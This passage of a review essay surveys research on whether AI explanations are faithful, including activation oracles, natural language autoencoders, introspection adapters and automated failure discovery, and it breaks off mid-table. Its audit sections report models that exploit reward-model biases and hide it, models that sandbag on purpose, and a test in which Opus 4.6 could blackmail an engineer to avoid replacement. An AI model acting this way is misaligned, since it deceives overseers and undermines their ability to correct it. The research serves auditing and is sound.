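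One of them concerns a self-driving car that will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. A reader who relied on the stated principle would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

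The principle sounds reasonable, and nothing in the explanation would make a reader suspicious. Only the second question reveals the problem. The researchers did not have to plant a hint, because the deciding factor was an ordinary part of the case.

In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor when the second person had a different level of education or a different occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect, so these results don't support the idea that misleading explanations mostly conceal prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the main difficulty was putting into words how the most relevant facts had affected the prediction. For instance, a reader told that "her master's degree makes a high income more likely" can't tell whether a bachelor's degree would have been enough.

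### Do explanations help people predict?

All the predictors in that study were models. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and collected the models' answers and explanations. They then made seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three sets freely, and the other four came from more controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

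Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 when the predictor was a weaker language model and by about 0.15 when it was a stronger one. These are plain differences in accuracy, so they are not comparable with the normalized gains above. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it.

The weaker predictor's gain may be partly an effect of the scoring. Without explanations, it got only 40.5 per cent right on one set of follow-up questions, which is worse than chance. The predictors could decline to guess if they thought the original answer gave them too little information, and declining probably lowered their scores. If so, some of the 0.30 gain comes from the predictor guessing more often when it had explanations.

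The results also depended on how Hong and Roth made the follow-up questions. When they added a fact to the question, for example, an explanation could help the weaker predictor more than the stronger one, which already got 62.7 per cent right without an explanation. A study that used only one kind of follow-up could therefore make the same explanations look much more or less useful.

Twenty-eight people did the test with GPT-4's explanations. They read about a "robot" that had answered a question, and guessed its answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalized gain of about 0.05. That is around 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

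Hong and Roth present this as evidence that explanations help people predict the model, but the explanations barely improved people's guesses while making them much more confident. People always saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so the repetition may have contributed to their confidence. Still, the result fits the experiments on X-rays, cars and incomes, in which prose made people more willing to follow a model without helping them notice its errors.

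The participants' comments suggest that an explanation was most useful when it contained a rule that applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to infer the model's answer about whether few American pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which didn't determine whether the model would consider police officers to be in danger. A participant inferred that it would, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

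The language model's guesses matched people's on only about 60 per cent of the questions that both answered, and random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. A large gain when a language model does the predicting is therefore weak evidence that a doctor or loan officer would gain as much.

More capable predictors may also gain less from explanations, because they can predict more without them. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Gemini's gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at 23 per cent compared with 34 per cent for Qwen.

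### Answers longer than yes or no

In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used questions that need a short written answer. Three small models read a passage, answered one question about it and explained the answer. GPT-5-mini then tried to predict the exact answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers compared six kinds of explanation over 1,204 pairs of questions:

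| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Fixed sentence quoting the most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fixed sentences quoting an influential sentence and a word from it | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the feature attribution | 1.7 to 2.4 |
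| Fixed sentence quoting the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The rewriting result is relevant to systems that turn SHAP values into narratives. A readable sentence about the influential evidence was far less useful for predicting the model than a clumsy one that quoted the evidence. People may well prefer the fluent version, even though its fluency added no information about the model.

Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin, although it had no clear advantage in the yes-or-no study. Part of the margin probably comes from general information about the passage rather than about the particular model. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama 3 itself.

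The reasoning may also have given away some answers. In the successful example that Hong and Roth print, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini could therefore predict that the model would give no answer, without any information about how the model usually decides. The large gains for step-by-step reasoning are hard to interpret without knowing how common such leakage was.

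### Useful on average, but missing the decisive fact

The results of the hint tests and the prediction tests are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a credit model bases most decisions on savings and employment, as its explanations state, but approves anyone whose application includes a note of support from the branch manager. If two applications in 100 include such a note, leaving it out of the explanation can cause a predictor to make at most two more wrong guesses in 100. The explanation might still raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent. But the note's effect could be the most important fact about the model for an auditor.

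An explanation can therefore help a reader predict a model's answers on average and still omit an influence, such as a hint, that decided a particular answer. The results of Hase and Potts also suggest that the two tests measure different things. They trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers. This training raised the score on questions with planted hints by 35 points, but raised accuracy on ordinary changed questions by only 2 points. Learning to mention a hint is evidently much easier than learning to describe everything else that affects an answer.

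Most of this evidence comes from yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. In the medical and financial tasks, the prompt also listed every relevant feature, so the model only had to pick the right ones to mention. The causes of everyday errors can be much harder to guess. Karvonen and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with two inputs called "max" and "min", wrongly assuming that these were the limits of the result. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

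They found the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again, which is also the best way to check a self-explanation. A bank could change the savings figure in a refused applicant's file and see whether the model still refuses the loan. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars. That is too much to spend on every chatbot reply, but very little for a refused loan. The applicant has no access to the model, so the bank or an auditor would have to run the test.

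## Can explanations be drawn from a model's internal states?

An auditor can test what influenced a loan decision by changing the application and running the model again, but must first think of something to change. The model's own explanation may mention savings or employment and omit the branch manager's note that determined the outcome. Some researchers therefore look in the model's internal states for factors to test.

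For each token it reads or writes, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The model calculates its next token from these activations, so anything that influenced an answer should leave some trace in them, even if the model's output never mentions it.

A model's activations consist of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly, and older tools translate them only in part. The logit lens lists the words that an activation favours. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features from a fixed dictionary, and a person or another model then has to label those features. Newer methods translate activations into whole sentences.

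*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for describing a model's activations instead of asking the model to explain itself, which would be simpler. A model that answers a question about an earlier reply can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and these may have played no part in the reply. A model that deceived the user the first time could also do so again.

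### Questions about a secret word

In the game Taboo, a model has to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever using it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used models fine-tuned for this game to test activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the Taboo model on a prompt and copy its activations from a layer halfway through.
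2. Write a question about the secret word for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each copied activation.
3. Add each copied activation to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder.
4. Let the oracle generate an answer.

Activations from different layers differ in size, so the third step needs a common scale. If *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *v* is the copied one, the new activation is

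$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In words: stretch or shrink *v* to the length of *h*, then add it.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model from before its Taboo training and learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model had received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others are yes-or-no questions about a piece of text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the copied activations. None of the examples comes from a fine-tuned model, so the secret-word test differs greatly from the training.

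Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle with the best earlier tools that use a model's internals:

| Test | Oracle | Best earlier internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Give the secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% |
| State an instruction that the model received in code and learned not to reveal | 59% | 52% |
| Identify what harmful fine-tuning changed | 2 out of 5 points | 2 out of 5 points |

The oracle's Taboo score is five times that of its rival, but it still got the word wrong about four times in five. In one of the three tests involving secrets, the oracle did worse than a cruder kind of method, such as having the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is". For the harmful fine-tuning, an answer earned two points by identifying the subject, such as risky financial advice. A higher score may not have been possible, because the models mostly behaved well outside that subject.

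Oracles also tend to give an answer whether or not the activations support one, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also pick up a plausible answer from the question itself. If an auditor asks whether the applicant's age influenced the decision, the oracle could answer yes just because age often matters in lending.

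### A blind spot for the trained word

An auditor might expect better answers from an oracle trained on the suspect model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play Taboo with five different secret words, and trained an oracle on the activations of each version. For the models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the oracles recovered the exact word at these rates:

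| Oracle's training | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% |
| On a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| On a model with the same secret word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still detect the word in the third oracle's own activations, even though the oracle did not report it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped to tell one answer from another. The effect was smaller for Taboo models trained to refuse, whose words were harder for all the oracles to recover.

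Karvonen and colleagues avoided this fault by training their oracles on the original model. Their success rate was 21 per cent. The 94 per cent rate comes from a different model and different prompts, some of which asked for a hint, so the difference does not show that oracles have become four times as accurate.

### From numbers to text and back

An oracle needs a question, but an auditor may not know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns the activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

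Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one, *ĥ*. They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average.

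The first copy initially produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers begin by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the first copy writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that help the second copy rebuild the activation more accurately. The final scores are between 0.6 and 0.8.

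This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. A penalty for straying too far from the initial style helps prevent this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written the second line, included "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation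 changed the rhyme in roughly half of the attempts. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The descriptions were more useful when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. They referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggested that the model was inferring the user's native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an auditor directly to these examples.

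### An audit for a hidden objective

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's outputs during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Haiku had learned to exploit many of these biases and to hide this.

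An AI agent then investigated Haiku. To succeed, the agent had to discover that Haiku knew its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, exploited errors in reward models. Noticing the habits was not enough. Agents with autoencoder descriptions could do this without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Giving agents a sparse autoencoder instead did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

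The descriptions added nothing when agents could search the early training documents, which included the invented study; search alone worked well. Nor did the descriptions help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models, so the result depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers had also extended the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but probably favoured their method.

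### False claims about the input

The descriptions often contain false statements. For the rabbit couplet, they included the phrase "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

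Most errors were close to the passage's subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

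The researchers therefore advise looking for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other means. This is good advice for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the prompt. But auditors are more interested in what the model was planning or suspecting, and the researchers could not measure how often the descriptions were wrong about that.

### Identifying is not explaining

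Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the training objective. Successfully rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text has enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Suppose an autoencoder for a loan model produced this description: "An unemployed applicant with little in savings; the model is about to refuse because he is young." The facts about employment and savings might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, training would not correct the claim about his age, even if age had no effect on the decision. A false reason could also score better than a true one if its wording brought the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

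There is good evidence that the descriptions identify what an activation relates to. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested them with word arithmetic such as "king minus man plus woman", combining three activations and having an autoencoder describe the result. For activations taken at the words themselves, the description contained the expected fourth word (here, "queen") 80 to 87 per cent of the time. But knowing that an activation relates to queens does not tell us what the model will do with it.

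Supporters of the method can reply that some experiments do test how an activation affects the model's output. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and altering the activation to match, made it give odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but think it could just as well represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

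The distinction hardly matters to an engineer who only wants to change the output, but it matters a great deal for claims that a model knows it is being tested, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4 per cent of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Making the test prompts more realistic generally reduced the rate.

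Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely reflected exam-style formatting would produce the same pattern. They add that auditors lack independent checks for hidden beliefs and objectives, where they need them most. This is convincing for beliefs, which nobody can observe, but less so for objectives, because an auditor can still look for their source in the training data or test whether they predict the model's behaviour, as with the Russian replies.

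### Fewer false claims, and too much training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations more accurate. They gave the autoencoder activations from many layers and earlier tokens instead of a single activation. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the input. The only clear loss was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

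Applying the same reward throughout training worked badly because the descriptions became vague. One source text was about a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The version trained with the reward throughout described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". This description is less likely to be wrong, but it gives an investigator less to follow up.

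Claims about the model's inner state also did not affect the reward, because the judge could not check them. So even the improved descriptions could be accurate about the loan application but wrong about why the model was going to refuse.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but that the descriptions then became less likely to reveal a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem, or the period a passage of prose came from. One explanation is that such information does little to help rebuild the activation, so other details gradually displace it.

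In another of their tests, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, a black square that marked the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. The researchers removed the last mark to see whether it had caused the error, and a judge tried to determine this from a description. Scores did not improve after the early rounds, and most changes to the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing note that the study of prompt changes by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that descriptions of activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit would change the answer. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to contest a decision.

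### Making a fine-tuned model report its habits

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned, rather than a single activation. These reports concern lasting tendencies, whereas the trained admissions of misconduct discussed later concern one particular answer.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One version played down fire risks, for example, and another always recommended the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter across these versions to make each one describe its own behaviour when asked. A typical target answer was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." Finally, they trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones. An auditor can then attach the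 adapter to a new version of the same model and ask that version about any unusual behaviour.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had troubling hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. An AI agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With the adapter, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The next best method, which did not use the model's internals, reached 53 per cent, and the best earlier method that did reached 44 per cent.

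Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models that an attacker could have trained to obey harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of the nine, a summary of the adapter's reports helped identify the right behaviour at least once, though the reports never mentioned the cipher. On a copy of the model with 52 reward-model biases, 16 came out with the adapter and 2 without it. But the reports never mentioned the underlying aim of pleasing the reward model, which the autoencoder descriptions had helped to uncover in a similar model.

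False alarms are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it report some of them anyway. In another test, two models deliberately did worse than they could, and 33.0 per cent of their replies with the adapter included a claim of this kind. For comparable models without the behaviour, the figure was 15.8 per cent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model underperforms on purpose. One such reply should raise that to only about 19 per cent:

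$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.330}{0.10 \times 0.330 + 0.90 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

That might justify a closer look at the model, but not an accusation against its developer.

A bank is also more likely to damage a model by accident than to plant a secret behaviour in it. It might fine-tune a model on customer service conversations and unknowingly weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They measured how each model's answers to harmful requests differed from the original model's, and trained adapters to describe the difference. Anyone can check these descriptions by repeating the measurement. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and kinds of harm that were not in their training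 data.

### Leads for the investigator

The bank should not give the loan applicant any of these texts as the reason for his refusal. If a description suggested that his age had counted against him, the bank would first have to test this by changing the ages in his and other applicants' files. If the decisions changed, the bank could report the test results without mentioning activations. If they did not, sending him the description would have given him a false reason to contest the decision.

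An auditor can use the same description as a lead, because one correct, unexpected lead may be worth the time spent on several wrong ones. An audit report could include the description to show how the investigation began, as long as it kept the description separate from the evidence that confirmed it.

A description that mentions nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence, and Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could take it as exoneration. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Reading what the model wrote revealed this suspicion more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. One reason is that the autoencoder covered only 50 tokens of a reply thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did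 not mention it. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

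## How are recurring failures found and described in words?

An auditor who has a model's answers but not its activations can still look for patterns in its mistakes. Suppose the bank's credit model misjudges 15 per cent of applicants. That figure doesn't help the manager decide which applicants a loan officer should review. A list of 900 misjudged applicants would contain the pattern, but he would have to find it himself. A sentence such as "The model often refuses self-employed applicants whose income varies from month to month" is short enough to give to every loan officer. An auditor can test it on new applications, and a developer can collect more data on self-employed people.

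*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes one recurring failure of CLIP, a model that many image generators used to turn prompts into numbers, as "ignores quantifiers". CLIP produced nearly the same numbers for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". Someone who has read the description can also expect trouble with "a street with several cars", without having seen that example.

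### How large a gap counts as a failure?

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, define a described failure for models that process images. A sentence *s* describes a failure mode if

$$\omega_s < \omega_{\text{avg}} - \beta$$

where *ω<sub>s</sub>* is the model's average performance on the images that the sentence fits, *ω*<sub>avg</sub> is its average on all the images, and *β* is a margin that the user chooses.

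Suppose a model looks for pedestrians in 1,000 street photographs. It is right on 85 per cent of them overall, but on only 62 per cent of the 100 taken at night. If the margin is 15 points, a sentence qualifies as a description of a failure when the model's accuracy on the photographs it describes is below 70 per cent. "A street at night" qualifies because the gap is 23 points. But the night photographs account for only 38 of the model's 150 errors, so fixing all of them would still leave about three quarters of the errors.

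A similar gap would mean much less with a small sample. If there were only eight night photographs and the model got five right, its accuracy would be 62.5 per cent. A model that was right 85 per cent of the time in any light would do at least this badly on eight photographs about 11 per cent of the time, but it would almost never get as few as 62 right out of 100. A gap is more likely to appear by chance when someone tries many sentences. With 20 irrelevant sentences that each fit a different eight photographs, the chance that at least one shows a gap this large is about 89 per cent, so a promising sentence needs to be tested on new cases.

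A sentence can also be too broad. Suppose 40 of the 100 night photographs were taken in the rain, and the model got 14 of those right, compared with 48 of the 60 dry ones. Its accuracy was 35 per cent on rainy nights and 80 per cent on dry nights, the latter only 5 points below its average. "A street at night" still meets the definition, but an engineer who collected more night photographs for training would mostly get dry streets, which the model already handles fairly well. Even "a rainy street at night" might not identify the cause, since the photographer could have used a worse camera in the rain.

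### From failed cases to a sentence

Researchers usually collect a model's errors, group similar ones, have a language model propose a description of each group, and test the description on new cases. They carry out each step in different ways, and some skip the last.

Csurka and colleagues describe failures by choosing from a long list of ready-made sentences instead of generating new ones. Their software splits the images into easy and hard sets according to the model's confidence, then groups each set by content. It compares each hard group with the most similar easy group and looks for sentences that fit the hard group better. If the hard group shows wet streets at night and the easy group shows dry streets at night, "a street at night" fits both, so the software can drop it and keep "a wet road".

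This works without anyone labelling the images, which is useful when a model is used in a new city. However, a mistake the model makes with high confidence will end up among the easy images. The software also can't describe a failure missing from the list of sentences.

### Different meanings, same encoding

MultiMon, a system built by Tong and colleagues, searches for failures without using correct answers, by finding sentences that differ in meaning but that CLIP encodes similarly. If an image generator receives almost the same encoding for "a few books" and "many books", at least one of the pictures is likely to be wrong.

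Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on two collections of sentences, one of which was the basis for e-SNLI. From each collection, MultiMon took the 150 sentence pairs that CLIP encoded most similarly among those that a second text model rated as different in meaning. GPT-4 read these pairs and proposed general types of failure. It then wrote 82 new pairs for each type, and the researchers counted how many of them CLIP also encoded too similarly.

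GPT-4 described 14 failures, including trouble with negation, quantifiers and spatial relations. At least half of the new pairs worked for 12 of these failures, and at least 75 per cent worked for seven. Language models asked to name CLIP's failures without seeing any pairs found only 2 of the 14, and their descriptions had an average success rate of 29.3 per cent. Most of GPT-4's descriptions must therefore have come from the pairs it saw rather than from what it had already read about such models.

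The researchers also checked the pictures that five image generators, including DALL-E and Midjourney 5.1, produced from these prompts. The generators made errors on 80.0 per cent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5 per cent for a baseline. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply to new cases. However, GPT-4 wrote both the descriptions and most of the tests, so it could have filled in details that a vague description left out.

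The failures that MultiMon found depended on the sentences it searched. It found that CLIP confuses past, present and future events only when it searched MS-COCO, a collection of photo captions, and that CLIP has trouble with numbers only when it searched the other collection. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2023, so the 14 failures are now mainly of historical interest.

### How specific should a description be?

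To deal with overly broad descriptions, *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree. Given each question and its solution, GPT-4o mini writes a phrase describing the skill required. Software groups questions with similar phrases, then repeatedly divides each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. GPT-4o mini then describes every group by summarising the descriptions below it in the tree.

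The tree is built without using the tested model's answers. Software then calculates the model's accuracy for each group. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 per cent of the problems that required counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1 per cent of those that required analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

To find weaknesses, the software starts from the top of the tree. It selects a group if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold, both on the group as a whole and on every direct subgroup with at least 20 questions. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a model does badly on algebra overall but well on the four basic operations, so the software moves past "algebra" and may select "abstract algebra" further down. Similarly, it would pass over "a street at night" because the model does well enough on dry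 nights.

The significance test gives some protection against chance results in small samples. If the threshold is 40 per cent, a group of five questions that the model got all wrong would not qualify, because a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent would have a 7.8 per cent chance of missing all five. But the software tests many groups without correcting for their number, so some will qualify by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

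To measure accuracy, the EvalTree paper simulated a model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. The simulated model solved 14 per cent of questions involving one of these weaknesses, less than 3 per cent of those involving two, and 70 per cent of the rest. The paper compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff gives a language model 50 failed and 50 solved questions and asks it for weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the questions into 20 skills at a single level and picks the skills with the lowest accuracy.

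| Method, naming ten weaknesses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of questions under each named weakness that involve a planted one, averaged over the named weaknesses. Recall is the share of each planted weakness's questions that the named weaknesses cover, averaged over the planted weaknesses. F1 combines the two. EvalTree missed more than the others, but its descriptions were much more specific. For a planted weakness concerning Vieta's formulas, which connect the coefficients of a polynomial with its roots, EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff's description was "the properties of polynomials and their roots".

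All these scores depend on GPT-4o mini's judgement of which questions involve a given weakness, and a mathematician might sort them differently. Results from a real model are also more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 48.7 per cent of the MATH test questions right. TextDiff listed matrices and determinants among the model's weaknesses, but the model scored 60.0 per cent on new questions of that kind, well above its average. EvalTree found a severe weakness in polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model scored 16.7 per cent, but it also listed work with different numeral systems, where the score was 46.5 per cent. Under Csurka and colleagues' definition, that would count as a failure only if the margin were set at about two points or less.

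### Training on the described weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could help improve a model. They gave GPT-4o mini one of EvalTree's descriptions at a time and had it write new questions and answers on that weakness, 128 in all. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on these raised its accuracy on the MATH test questions from 48.7 to 52.4 per cent. The same procedure raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming, from 29.2 to 36.9 per cent.

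For comparison, the researchers generated the same number of examples from only a general description of the skills in the benchmark. The gain on MATH was 2.5 times as large with EvalTree's descriptions, so general guidance gave a gain of about 1.5 points. EvalTree's descriptions also led to larger gains than descriptions from TextDiff and QualEval. The gains were slightly larger than those from training on questions taken directly from the benchmark, which should have had an advantage because they resembled the test more closely.

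The averages come from five training runs each, and the differences are too large to be due to the randomness of training. It is less clear that the descriptions of weaknesses caused them. When GPT-4o mini wrote a question about a weakness, its prompt also included five existing questions from that part of the tree, while the prompt with general guidance included five from the whole benchmark. The examples alone might have steered it towards the weak areas. A run with the same examples and no description would have shown whether the description made a difference.

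The way the software built the tree also mattered on DS-1000, where a different grouping method reached only 33.4 per cent accuracy, although the result on MATH was about the same. The scores cover the whole test, so they don't show whether the models improved most in the areas that the descriptions named. Still, this is the most direct evidence that somebody can act on an automatically written description of a failure. Here the descriptions guided the choice of training examples, which is different from telling a model how to correct a particular answer.

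### Where a failure stops

EvalTree can only find weaknesses that a benchmark already covers. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present ProbeLLM, which starts from a benchmark but uses GPT-5.2 to write new questions. GPT-5.2 can use web searches and Python code to establish the answers. Some of the new questions cover new subjects, while others are small variations on earlier questions.

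The software has to decide which earlier question to develop next. For a question *v* that itself came from question *u*, it calculates

$$\hat{p}(v) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here *p̂(v)* is the share of follow-ups to *v* that the model got wrong, *N(v)* and *N(u)* are the numbers of follow-ups to *v* and *u*, and *c* sets how strongly to favour questions with few follow-ups. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *N(u)* is 12. A question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. A question with one failure in two follow-ups scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the software tries it next despite its lower failure rate.

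After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. The software groups the failures by both question and error, so two database questions can fall into different groups if the tested model went wrong in different ways. A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and some from the group's edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

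These pairs help determine which cases the description should cover. If the pedestrian model failed on a wet street at night and succeeded on an otherwise similar dry one, the pair would suggest that rain contributed to the failure. But the closest success in the collection may differ in several other ways, which would make the comparison much less informative.

One of ProbeLLM's descriptions concerns the design of a library database. The model creates a separate table for authors but also stores the author in the books table, which brings back the duplication the design was supposed to remove. A database engineer can check this against the failed cases. According to the description, the root cause "appears to be pattern-matching against common schema templates". Comparing right and wrong answers can't establish that, so this claim resembles the mention of families that a narrator added to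 the house-price estimate.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect, an earlier system for finding weaknesses, and PAIR, whose original purpose was to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In each case Llama 3.1 8B was the model under test:

| Measure | ProbeLLM | AutoDetect | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
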